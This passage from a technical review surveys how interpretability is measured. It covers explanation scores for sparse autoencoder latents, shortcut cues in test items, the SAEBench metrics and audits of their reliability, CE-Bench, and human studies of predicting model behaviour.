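The last row gives correlations, and the others give balanced accuracy. OpenAI's files list the five excerpts with the highest activity first, so the rule predicts activity throughout those five and nowhere else. GPT-4's input didn't include this order, so its predictions can't have relied on it.

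Neuronpedia didn't store the marks from its fuzzing runs, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code and inferred which version the site had used. A wrong guess would affect only the positions of the marks in inactive excerpts. If those positions were completely random, about one inactive excerpt in five would have a mark on the centre token, and the centre rule would average 0.880. This is still above 0.838, but the rule would beat the language models on only 523 of 1,001 runs. The mark-counting rule doesn't depend on these positions, so the evidence that the items leak the answer is stronger than the evidence for the exact figure of 0.979.

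It is less clear whether the language models used these shortcuts. In the first 50 latents, each of three judges had only 16 items on which the centre rule gave the wrong answer, and each judge got 14 or 15 of those items right. This is some evidence that the judges didn't rely on the centre mark. But they were somewhat more accurate on latents where counting marks worked better, so they may have used the number of marks.

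Chen also didn't show that the position cue changes how features rank. To test this, Chen scored 49 latents on the stored excerpts and on new text without the cue, using Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. The two rankings correlated at 0.732, higher than the stored scores' correlation with the strength of the cue (0.512). The result didn't meet the standard for harm that Chen had set in advance. But the test could easily have missed a smaller effect, because on artificial rankings it detected the problem every time only when the cue had a weight of at least 70%.

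A tradeoff curve also depends on the level of the scores, and a shortcut could affect some models more than others. The centre rule should work best for features with a single sharp peak, so a model with many such features might score higher than one whose features are active over whole phrases. Chen didn't compare models in this way.

### Real and shuffled descriptions

Chen's new text consisted of 64-token windows, usually five where the latent was active and five chosen at random. In the active windows, the peak could fall anywhere. Even the best rule based on position alone now had a correlation of only 0.015 with the true activity. Chen then gave two judges either the right descriptions or shuffled ones, which belonged to other latents:

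| Judge | Right descriptions | Shuffled descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |

Both judges clearly used the descriptions. Of Jev's 0.331, about 0.285 came from picking the right tokens within a window and the rest from telling active windows from inactive ones. Jev had averaged 0.478 on the stored excerpts, and it scored lower on the new windows for 44 of the 49 latents. The cue may not explain the whole drop, because the new windows were also longer and had a different mix of active and inactive text.

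A control with shuffled descriptions can underestimate how much of a score is possible without descriptions. Chen trained a small network to predict activity on the stored excerpts, and it scored 0.526 on new latents when given their descriptions. The same kind of network, trained without any descriptions, scored 0.438. With shuffled descriptions, the first network kept only 31% of its score, probably because the wrong descriptions misled it.

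Removing the fuzzing cues should be simple. If each inactive excerpt had marks in the same positions as a randomly chosen active excerpt of the same length, any rule that used only the marks would score 0.5 on average. Chen proved this but didn't build a test set that way.

### Changing a feature and checking the output

A description can predict a feature's activity and still be misleading about what the feature does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tests whether GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL predict the neurons' activity and whether they accurately describe what the neurons do.

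The researchers took 300 neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. They collected sentences that fitted each description and other text where the neuron was active. The neurons were active on 64% of the text that fitted their descriptions, and 50% of the text where they were active fitted the descriptions. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not on "Thursday".

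According to the paper, a high score can hide such errors. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its description is "2000 and 2001". The original simulation test uses the five excerpts with the highest activity and five random ones. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.999^5, or about 0.5%. The description would probably get a perfect score even though it wrongly includes "2001".

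The second test was an intervention. The model reads "The year after 2023 is", but the researchers replace a neuron's activity with its value on "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. The researchers ran swaps of this kind on tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places, using three ways to choose the neurons:

- how confidently GPT-4's descriptions linked them to the concept
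- how closely their activity tracked the concept
- at random.

On most tasks, choosing neurons by their descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random. On numbers, it worked better than random choice but much worse than choosing neurons by their activity. So some neurons did have a causal role, but the descriptions mostly failed to identify them.

This is good evidence against using these descriptions to decide which neurons to edit. It is weaker evidence about explanation scores in general, because the study tested only one explainer on one model's neurons. The study also found no task where changing a single neuron changed the answer. If a concept is spread over hundreds of neurons, a description of one neuron could be accurate even if changing that neuron has no visible effect.

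Even when an SAE latent clearly affects the output, the effect often differs from what the latent's input description suggests. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) amplified latents in Gemma 2 2B and recorded which tokens became more likely. They studied 215 latents with well-supported descriptions of both the text that activated them and the output they promoted. For 70.7% of the latents, the two descriptions had different meanings. These meanings were usually still related. For example, a latent that responded to tourism promoted destinations such as Malibu. But one that responded to "progress" promoted British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". The percentage depends on the line between related and equivalent meanings, which the researchers drew with help from a language model.

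Intervention tests need null models too. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs whose latent directions had to stay close to random starting directions. One test was to change a single fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. The restricted SAE scored 0.73 and an ordinary one scored 0.72. Their explanation scores were also close, at 0.88 for the restricted SAE and 0.90 for the ordinary one.

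This restriction still leaves room for learning. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, so a unit-length direction could combine 0.8 times its starting direction with 0.6 times a learned perpendicular one (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1). When the directions were completely fixed, the editing score fell to about 0.56. The editing test can therefore detect directions with nothing learned in them, but it may not distinguish partly learned directions from fully learned ones.

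### Controls to publish beside a score

Anyone who uses explanation scores to compare models should publish at least the following for each model:

| Control | What to publish | What a good result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | The scores of several random networks with the same design and weight scale | The text and the network's design produce the score without any learning |
| Noise input | The trained model's score when tokens have no consistent representation | The test gives high scores to almost anything |
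| Token entropy | The share of latents that score well and are active on many different tokens | All the well-described latents are word detectors |
| Rules without descriptions | The best score from position, number of marks or order, on the same items | Simple cues in the test items are enough to get the score |
| Shuffled descriptions | The judge's score with descriptions of other features | The judge would do as well with any description |
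| Intervention | The effect of changing the described features, compared with the same number of random ones | The described features matter no more than others in the tasks tested |

The random-weight control probably takes the most compute, because each random network needs its own SAE and descriptions. Korznikov and colleagues recommend reporting the gap on each measure separately instead of an overall pass or fail. This is especially sensible for a tradeoff curve, because two models could both pass with very different gaps.

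If a model passes all these controls, its descriptions carry real information about what it learned, and at least some of the described features affect its output. A high score would then be meaningful evidence about the model. A low score could still result from a poor explainer. Paulo and Belrose (2025) try to avoid this problem in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* by scoring latents without writing descriptions.

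## Using sparse autoencoder benchmark suites to score a model

Explanation scores measure only one property of a model's latents. Benchmark suites for SAEs add other tests, such as whether changing a latent affects only one concept. The standard suite is SAEBench, which has eight metrics. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran them on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs.

Karvonen and colleagues wanted to find out which way of training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) works best, so they compared SAEs trained on the same language model. A tradeoff curve instead requires comparing different language models using the same SAE training method. The researchers warn that they didn't design the metrics for this kind of comparison.

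### The eight metrics

| Group | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activity |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | The average explanation score of 1,000 latents, using a detection test |
| Concept detection | Sparse probing | How well one latent, or a few, can identify a known concept |
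| Concept detection | Feature absorption | How much of a concept its main latents miss and other latents cover |
| Disentanglement | RAVEL | Whether changing latents alters one fact about a thing but not others |
| Disentanglement | Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether ablating the latents for a misleading cue corrects a biased classifier |
| Disentanglement | Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether ablating one category's latents harms only that category's classifier |
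| Disentanglement | Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge and spares other knowledge |

The reconstruction metric is

loss recovered = (H_SAE − H_zero) / (H_model − H_zero).

H_model is the model's normal loss, H_SAE is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activity at one layer, and H_zero is its loss when zeros replace that activity. If these are 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0, the score is a near-perfect 0.95, even though the typical probability of the right token has dropped from 13.5% to about 9%. The score also depends on H_zero. If another model had an H_zero of 6.0, the same rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.4 would give a score of 0.90.

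To test for sentiment, for example, sparse probing finds the latent whose average activation differs most between positive and negative product reviews, trains a classifier on that latent alone, and tests the classifier on new reviews. High accuracy suggests that the SAE has a latent for sentiment, even though it was trained without sentiment labels.

Feature absorption happens because SAE training favours using few latents. Everything red is coloured, so an SAE with one latent for "red" and one for "coloured" needs both whenever red comes up. It can save a latent by learning "red" and "coloured but not red" instead. The exceptions often look arbitrary. A latent for words that start with S might be active on 95% of them and miss the other 5%, because other latents have taken those words over. For each word, SAEBench estimates how much of the "starts with S" signal comes from the main latents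 and how much from the others:

absorption = others / (others + main).

If the main latents contribute 1 unit and the others contribute 3, absorption is 0.75. SAEBench averages this over many words and reports one minus the average, so that a higher score is better.

RAVEL tests whether latents keep facts separate. For example, it copies some of Tokyo's latent values into a prompt about Paris. Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

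SCR and TPP rely on ablation. In SCR, a classifier learns from biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so it picks up gender along with profession. Ablating the gender latents should make the classifier better at recognizing professions on balanced data. Both tests let you choose how many latents to ablate, and "top-10" means ten.

The explanation score is the judge's plain accuracy on 14 excerpts per latent, ten of which are random and nearly always inactive. A judge that always answered "inactive" would therefore score about 0.71.

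### Better reconstruction and mixed results elsewhere

Most work on SAE design aims for better reconstruction at a given L0, the average number of latents active at once. Karvonen and colleagues found that these gains don't reliably improve the other metrics.

Matryoshka SAEs are the clearest case. Each of their nested groups of latents has to reconstruct the activity by itself, so the SAE learns broad concepts as well as narrow ones. On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,000 latents and an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activity less well than BatchTopK and TopK SAEs but scored best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Above an L0 of 200, they often lost this lead.

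Increasing the dictionary size also improves some metrics and worsens others. As the number of latents grew from 4,000 to 65,000, explanation scores and loss recovered generally rose. Absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and SCR got worse in most. An evaluator who used a larger SAE on Gemma would therefore find the model more or less interpretable depending on the metric.

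Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the metrics into a single score, because any weights would be arbitrary. A tradeoff curve needs one number per model, so an evaluator has to choose one metric in advance or draw a separate curve for each.

### Matching the SAEs across models

A difference between two language models' benchmark scores means little unless their SAEs match in every other way. Karvonen and colleagues trained all their SAEs on the same text in the same order, and an evaluator comparing models should do the same. The same text may still favour one model, because the choice of text affects an SAE's error and could affect it differently for models trained on different data. On Gemma-2-9B, *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that SAEs trained on clinical text left a smaller error than those from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on broader text.

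Each SAE is trained on a single layer, and scores vary a lot between layers. In Gemma Scope, sparse probing scores rise in later layers, while unlearning scores are close to zero at the last layer tested. Matching layers between models of different depths is hard. Karvonen and colleagues used "middle" layers throughout, but these were layer 12 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of 12 in Pythia-160M. Testing several layers in each model would be safer.

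An evaluator also has to choose the dictionary width for each model. They can hold constant either the number of latents or the ratio of latents to model dimensions, and neither is obviously better. A dictionary of 16,384 latents is about 21 times as large as Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions but only about 7 times as large as Gemma-2-2B's 2,304.

An evaluator usually can't match two models' SAEs on both sparsity and reconstruction quality. If one model's activity is harder to compress, its SAE will either reconstruct it less well with, say, 50 active latents or need more than 50 to do equally well. The best option is probably to train SAEs at several sparsity levels, then compare the models once at equal L0 (the average number of active latents) and once at equal loss recovered. If the two comparisons rank the models differently, the result depends on which measure the evaluator held constant.

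### Scores that rise with the model's knowledge

Even with matching SAEs, several metrics partly measure capability. Sparse probing, absorption, SCR and TPP all assume that the model represents concepts such as spelling and professions well. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappeared on Pythia-160M, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to the small model's weaker representations of these concepts. A more capable model could therefore score as more interpretable just by representing professions better, which is a serious problem for a tradeoff curve.

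Karvonen and colleagues also compared a trained Pythia-1B with a randomly initialized one. A classifier using the model's full activations, without an SAE, was right 94% of the time on the trained model and 84% on the random one. The trained model's SAEs scored much higher than the random model's on sparse probing and SCR, and slightly higher on explanation scores, but lower on TPP.

The researchers don't think this makes TPP a bad metric, because it measures changes in accuracy within one model, and classifiers on the random model start from a much lower accuracy. That is a fair defence of using TPP to compare SAEs, but also a good reason not to use it to rank language models.

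### Auditing the metrics

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) tests whether SAEBench's metrics work even for their original purpose. It covers explanation scores, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and sae-probes, a later addition to the suite that runs sparse probing on 113 datasets instead of five and tunes each classifier more carefully.

Chanin first ran each metric five times on one Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation of the five scores, s, gives the smallest gap between two single runs that is unlikely to be noise:

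minimum reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s.

The 2.776 comes from the t-distribution and allows for estimating s from only five runs.

| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Explanation score | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, top-10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
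| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, top-50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

Suppose an evaluator runs two of these metrics once on each of two invented models:

| Metric | Model J | Model K | Gap | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation score | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| TPP, top-50 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.083 |

J leads on both. The TPP gap is three times as large as the other one, but it could easily be noise, while the gap in explanation scores is just large enough to count. Averaging three runs per SAE would lower the TPP threshold to about 0.048 by Chanin's formula, so a gap of 0.06 would count if it persisted. (The paper's text gives a multiplier that implies 0.034, which doesn't match the formula.)

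The gap in explanation scores still isn't good evidence that J is more interpretable than K. The thresholds account only for variation from rerunning a metric on an unchanged SAE, and they come from a single SAE. The standard deviation differed by up to about a factor of two across the four SAEs Chanin tested. If it were twice as large here, the threshold would be 0.032, and the gap of 0.02 would fall below it. J and K also need separate SAEs, and retraining either SAE with a new seed could change its score.

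Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each to measure how retraining affects scores. Only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that clearly exceeded the noise from retraining and from scoring at different points in training. Four of the seven were basic measures such as reconstruction error, and the other three were RAVEL and two versions of sae-probes. Explanation scores did not clearly separate the variants, and the choice of variant accounted for 16% of their variance. An evaluator who trains one SAE per language model can't tell how much of a gap between the models' scores comes from random variation in SAE training.

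#### Synthetic data with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Chanin also used artificial activations made from 16,384 known directions. The 35 SAEs trained on these activations had 4,096 latents each. Chanin checked whether the SAEs whose latents best matched the true directions also got the best scores. Explanation scores and RAVEL need real language, so Chanin left them out of this test.

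Sparse probing did fairly well. With 16 latents, its rank correlation with match quality was between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the type of concept. On the simplest concepts, though, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, so the scores couldn't distinguish good SAEs from better ones.

TPP's correlation at top-10 was about zero (−0.03). SCR's was 0.65 at top-10 but −0.64 at top-500, where better SAEs tended to score worse. Even at top-10, a perfect SAE built from the true directions scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. SCR's correlation also ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed how often the artificial features were active or how much their strength varied. This range is rough because it comes from only five trained SAEs per version, but it is still worrying for comparisons between language models, whose features probably differ in the same ways.

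#### Scores during training

A good metric should generally rise as an SAE trains. Chanin scored four SAEs at 28 points over 1.5 billion tokens of training. Sparse probing, sae-probes, explanation scores and RAVEL all improved. TPP fell for all four SAEs at top-50 and above, and SCR fell for two of the four at top-10, its standard setting.

Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP to evaluate SAEs, and that sae-probes is the most reliable metric in the audit. In this experiment, the differences between SAEs were five to seven times as large as the jitter between consecutive checkpoints on sae-probes, but only 1.8 times as large for explanation scores.

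But an SAE can score well on sae-probes even when its latents have the wrong directions. In another check, Chanin shuffled an SAE's dictionary so that each latent had some other latent's direction, which ruins the reconstruction. The sae-probes score stayed at 0.881 and the explanation score at 0.790, because both depend only on when latents are active. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR and TPP fell to about zero. An SAE with random weights and the same sparsity still scored 0.745 on sae-probes. Its explanation score was 0.694, about what a judge would get by always answering "inactive".

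Pairing sae-probes with RAVEL would cover this weakness, but SAEBench's RAVEL data works only for Gemma-2-2B. Anyone comparing other models would have to build a new version or use loss recovered as the second check.

### A benchmark without a language-model judge

*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) is a cheaper alternative to explanation scores and gives the same result every time. It uses 5,000 pairs of short stories about 1,000 subjects, and the two stories in each pair describe their subject in opposite ways. For "computer", one story describes an immensely powerful machine and the other a useless device that can't add two numbers.

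The program averages each latent's activity over each story, giving V₁ and V₂. It then calculates

contrast = max |V₁ − V₂|

independence = max |(V₁ + V₂) − average of V₁ + V₂ over all pairs|

score = contrast + independence − 0.25 × sparsity,

where both maximums are over latents, after rescaling, and the sparsity term penalizes SAEs with more active latents. A high contrast means that at least one latent responds very differently to the two stories. A high independence means that at least one latent responds unusually strongly or weakly to this subject.

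Across 48 SAEs, CE-Bench ordered 77.3% of pairs the same way as SAEBench's explanation scores (chance would be 50%), with a rank correlation of 0.71. This probably overstates the agreement, since Gulko and colleagues chose the sparsity penalty's weight of 0.25 to maximize agreement on those same SAEs. Without the penalty, the figures were 70.1% and 0.55. They also left out Matryoshka SAEs, the design for which SAEBench's metrics disagree most. Like the explanation scores they approximate, CE-Bench scores are higher for wider SAEs and vary with the layer.

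CE-Bench takes maximums, so each part of the score for a story pair can depend on a single latent, even if the others are hard to interpret. SAEBench's explanation score instead weights every sampled latent equally, although some contribute far more to the model's activity than others. Zhang and Wang (2026) found in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that, in a typical SAE with thousands of latents, the ten most frequently active supply 7.8% of the total activity on an input.

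These heavily used latents also tend to be harder to explain. In a test on more than 600 SAEs, a judge used a latent's description to rank three excerpts by how active the latent was on each. It got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents that contribute most and 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small and wasn't significant in two of the seven designs, but an average that weights all latents equally slightly overstates how interpretable most SAEs are.

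Zhang and Wang also describe a problem they call feature sharding, in which an SAE splits one concept between latents that are active in different contexts. For instance, one latent might represent colour in some kinds of sentence and another might represent it in others. Each could get an accurate description and a high score, even though it represents only part of the model's concept of colour.

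### Interpretability and usefulness for steering

An interpretability score might predict how well an SAE works for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the residual stream to push the model's output towards a concept such as "cake". In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (October 2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three language models to test whether those with higher explanation scores were better for steering. A language model judged whether the steered text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent.

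Interpretability and steering performance were positively but fairly weakly correlated, with a Kendall's rank correlation of 0.298. If there were no ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair would also be the better one for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs (0.54 at an L0 of about 50) and not clearly different from zero at an L0 of 160 or more. It also varied by language model, from 0.22 in Gemma-2-2B to 0.46 in Qwen-2.5-3B.

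Many latents have little effect on the output, so Wang and colleagues then selected those that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised steering scores by roughly a factor of two or more. The percentage improvement had no clear relationship with interpretability (−0.069, 95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.07). They interpret this as a widening gap between interpretability and usefulness, but an SAE that was already good for steering has less room for a large percentage gain, which weakens the evidence.

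### Activity that the SAE leaves out

An SAE never reconstructs a model's activity perfectly, and most of these metrics measure little of what it misses. Explanation scores and sparse probing use only the latents. SCR and TPP add the reconstruction error back after ablating latents, so that a large error doesn't disrupt the test. A model can therefore score well on the part of its activity that the SAE captures while the rest stays unexplained.

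Suppose J's SAE accounts for 70% of the variance in J's activity, and K's SAE accounts for 90% of the variance in K's. J still has the higher explanation score, 0.84 against 0.82, but its SAE misses three times as large a share of the variance. Multiplying the two figures would put K ahead, 0.74 to 0.59, but multiplying is another arbitrary weighting, so it is better to report both numbers.

The missing part is partly predictable. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error left by SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear formula applied to the original activity could predict about half of the error, though this ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones.

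The predictable half probably includes features that the SAE hasn't learned yet, and it shrinks as the dictionary grows. The other half stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of the Gemma models as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on this second half, its latents were harder to interpret. Both halves raised the model's loss in proportion to their size, so the second half also matters to the model's predictions.

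If that pattern holds for larger dictionaries, training bigger SAEs won't remove the problem. Two models could differ in how much of their activity current SAEs can't capture, and this might be a real difference in how interpretable the models are. An average over latents would leave it out.

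## Measuring whether people can predict the model

Circuit scores, explanation scores and SAE benchmarks all rely on breaking a model into parts, so they can miss whatever those parts leave out. Simulatability measures how well people predict the whole model's outputs, which avoids this problem. It is also the closest of the four families to what people usually mean by understanding something.

### How to run a prediction test

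Forward simulation, in which participants predict the model's output on a new input, is still done much as Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. For counterfactual simulation, later studies usually give participants the altered input and ask them to predict the model's output, which is easier to do at scale than asking them to find the alteration themselves.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests to isolate the effect of explanations. Their forward test works like this:

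1. The researchers recruit people with enough background to follow the explanations, and screen out anyone who misunderstands the task.
2. For practice, participants study 16 inputs with the model's outputs but no explanations.
3. They put the examples away and predict the model's outputs on 16 or 32 new inputs. This gives the baseline.
4. They study the same 16 practice examples again, now with explanations.
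5. They predict the outputs for the same new inputs a second time.

The score is

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations.

The test inputs have to be different from the explained ones because many explanations give away the output. Hase and Bansal also balanced the test inputs so that the model was right on half of them and wrong on the rest. Otherwise, participants could predict an accurate model well just by answering the questions correctly themselves. This design still doesn't rule out that a second look at the practice examples helps even without explanations. A control group that studied the examples twice without explanations would measure this effect.

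### Accuracy, gain and easy models

A model can be easy to predict without being easy to understand. People can predict that a calculator will answer 7 × 8 with 56 without knowing anything about its circuits. Likewise, if a model answers "yes" to 95% of the test questions, a participant who always guesses "yes" will be right 95% of the time. Conversely, a programmer may know every step of an encryption program but be unable to work out its output by hand.

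The gain removes some of this inflation, but it creates another problem, as these two invented models illustrate:

| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 90% | 95% | 5 points | 50% |
| M | 60% | 75% | 15 points | 37.5% |

People predict L better, but M has the larger gain because L's baseline accuracy left only 10 points to gain. Dividing the gain by the baseline error rate puts L ahead again. For a tradeoff curve, accuracy with explanations is a better measure of the model than the gain, which mostly measures the explanations, but that accuracy means little without the baseline.

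### How much explanations helped

Hase and Bansal tested how well 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics could predict the outputs of two neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a table of personal facts to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Without explanations, participants predicted correctly 63% of the time for the review model and 71% for the income model.

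The study compared five kinds of explanation. LIME lists the words or facts that mattered most, according to a simple approximation of the model. Anchor gives a rule under which the output would probably stay the same. Prototype shows a similar known case, and Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that would change the output. Composite combines all four. The gains in percentage points were:

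| Explanation | Reviews | Table | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | **11.3** | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | **9.5** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

The first two columns divide the results by type of data, and the last two divide the same results by type of test. Only the gains in bold were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons at the 5% level, we would expect about one significant result even if no explanation worked, so this is fairly weak evidence for either method. It also isn't good evidence that the other methods fail, since the margins of error were about 8 to 13 points.

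The Prototype result is closer than the others to a point on a tradeoff curve, because Prototype is a different model that classifies inputs by their similarity to stored cases. It was 0.3 points less accurate than the ordinary network on reviews and 1.6 points less accurate on the tabular data. Its counterfactual gain was the largest of the five, but the study was too small to establish that people can predict Prototype better than the ordinary network.

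Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people's ratings of an explanation indicate how well it helps them predict the model, though ratings are easier to collect than predictions. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. On the reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points.

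### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

One of Section 1's requirements for a valid score is that it predicts something useful, such as whether people can find a model's faults. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model.

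One version of the model used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight. Participants saw one of the two versions, either as a clear model with its weights shown or as a black box. Both versions gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every apartment, so almost the only difference between the groups was what they saw of the model.

In the first experiment, participants practised on 10 apartments and then guessed what the model would predict for 12 new ones. Their guesses were closest when they could see the weights of a two-feature model. They were furthest off when participants could see the weights of an eight-feature model, and were worse than when that model's weights were hidden. A simulatability score therefore depends on both the model and how much of it researchers display.

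The linear model added $350,000 for each bathroom, which made its prediction far too high for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Participants who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than those who saw the model as a black box. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices a tenth as high, but not in a third, where participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model.

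The fourth experiment used only the two-feature version, and the effect returned. It disappeared when a message pointed out the apartment's unusual layout, which suggests that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself. The evidence comes from laypeople doing one simple pricing task, so it may not apply to engineers debugging a network. But people were not best at catching the mistakes of the model they could predict best, which is a serious problem if the score is meant to measure how well people can oversee a model.

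### Right predictions from the wrong rule

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify wavy lines. The correct class depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained an added peak or an added valley. A heatmap highlighted the stretch that supposedly mattered, and the researchers shifted it so that it overlapped the true location by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants completed 20 practice trials with feedback and 20 test trials without it, then described the rule they thought the AI used.

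| Overlap with the true location | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, and accuracy didn't differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%. Raising an explanation's faithfulness score may therefore not help people if the explanation is still too inaccurate to use. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the worst heatmaps were useless or misleading.

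With fully correct heatmaps, 23 participants predicted at least 80% of the test cases correctly. Only 12 named the right rule, while 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. Some may have understood the rule without being able to state it. Even so, high accuracy is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks, and asking participants to state the rule is easy to add to any prediction test.

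The average of 69% also describes few participants, because one group did very well and another stayed near chance. Evaluators should publish the distribution of scores, because two models could have the same average even if one is moderately clear to everyone and the other is obvious to half the participants and baffling to the rest.

### Nine vision models compared directly

A tradeoff curve needs scores for several models on the same test. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected such scores in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* for nine image classifiers with roughly 7 million to 89 million parameters. They tested whether people could predict the activity of single units inside each model, rather than the model's outputs, making this a human counterpart to the explanation scores.

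For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new images would activate it more, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers sampled 84 units from each model and collected responses from 30 people per unit.

All nine models scored about 80%, although their accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to 85%. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest model in the study, and the newest designs did slightly worse. A tradeoff curve of these results would be nearly flat. When the researchers replaced the example photographs with synthetic images made to activate each unit, scores were lower and tended to fall as classification accuracy rose. Whether a tradeoff appears can therefore depend on which kind of explanation people receive.

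The test was also easy, since the new images were among the most extreme for each unit. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated it with images from the 99th percentile of activity, which still activate a unit unusually strongly. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic explanations it was close to chance. The units people found easiest on the original test weren't reliably the ones where accuracy stayed high on the harder test, so a ranking of models could change with difficulty too.

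The flat result doesn't rule out differences between models smaller than 10 points, because Zimmermann and colleagues chose their sample to detect a gap of that size. They also tested units in native coordinates, so a model that represents its concepts across many units could score badly even if people would understand it in terms of SAE latents.

### Explanations that language models write themselves

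A language model can explain its own answers in plain English, which participants can read without training. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether these explanations help people predict the model's answers. The 28 participants saw a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and GPT-4's answer. They then predicted GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question, for example about a sports car, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it.

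Average accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. On these figures, the explanations mostly raised people's confidence. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail irrelevant to the follow-up question.

The choice of follow-up questions affected accuracy far more than the explanations did. Without explanations, accuracy was 82% when the follow-up changed a quantifier, such as "all" to "some", and 36% when it reversed an assumption behind the question. People often predicted that GPT-4 would repeat its first answer, which worked well for small changes. An evaluator could therefore make the same model look easy or hard to predict by changing the mix of questions.

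### Language models in place of participants

Human studies are slow, so researchers often ask a language model to make the predictions instead. Hong and Roth gave their test to two such judges. On average, explanations from three language models raised accuracy by about 30 points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger one, compared with 2 points for people. The comparison is inexact because the human study covered only a subset of questions and only GPT-4's explanations. But on the questions people answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so it was a poor substitute for them.

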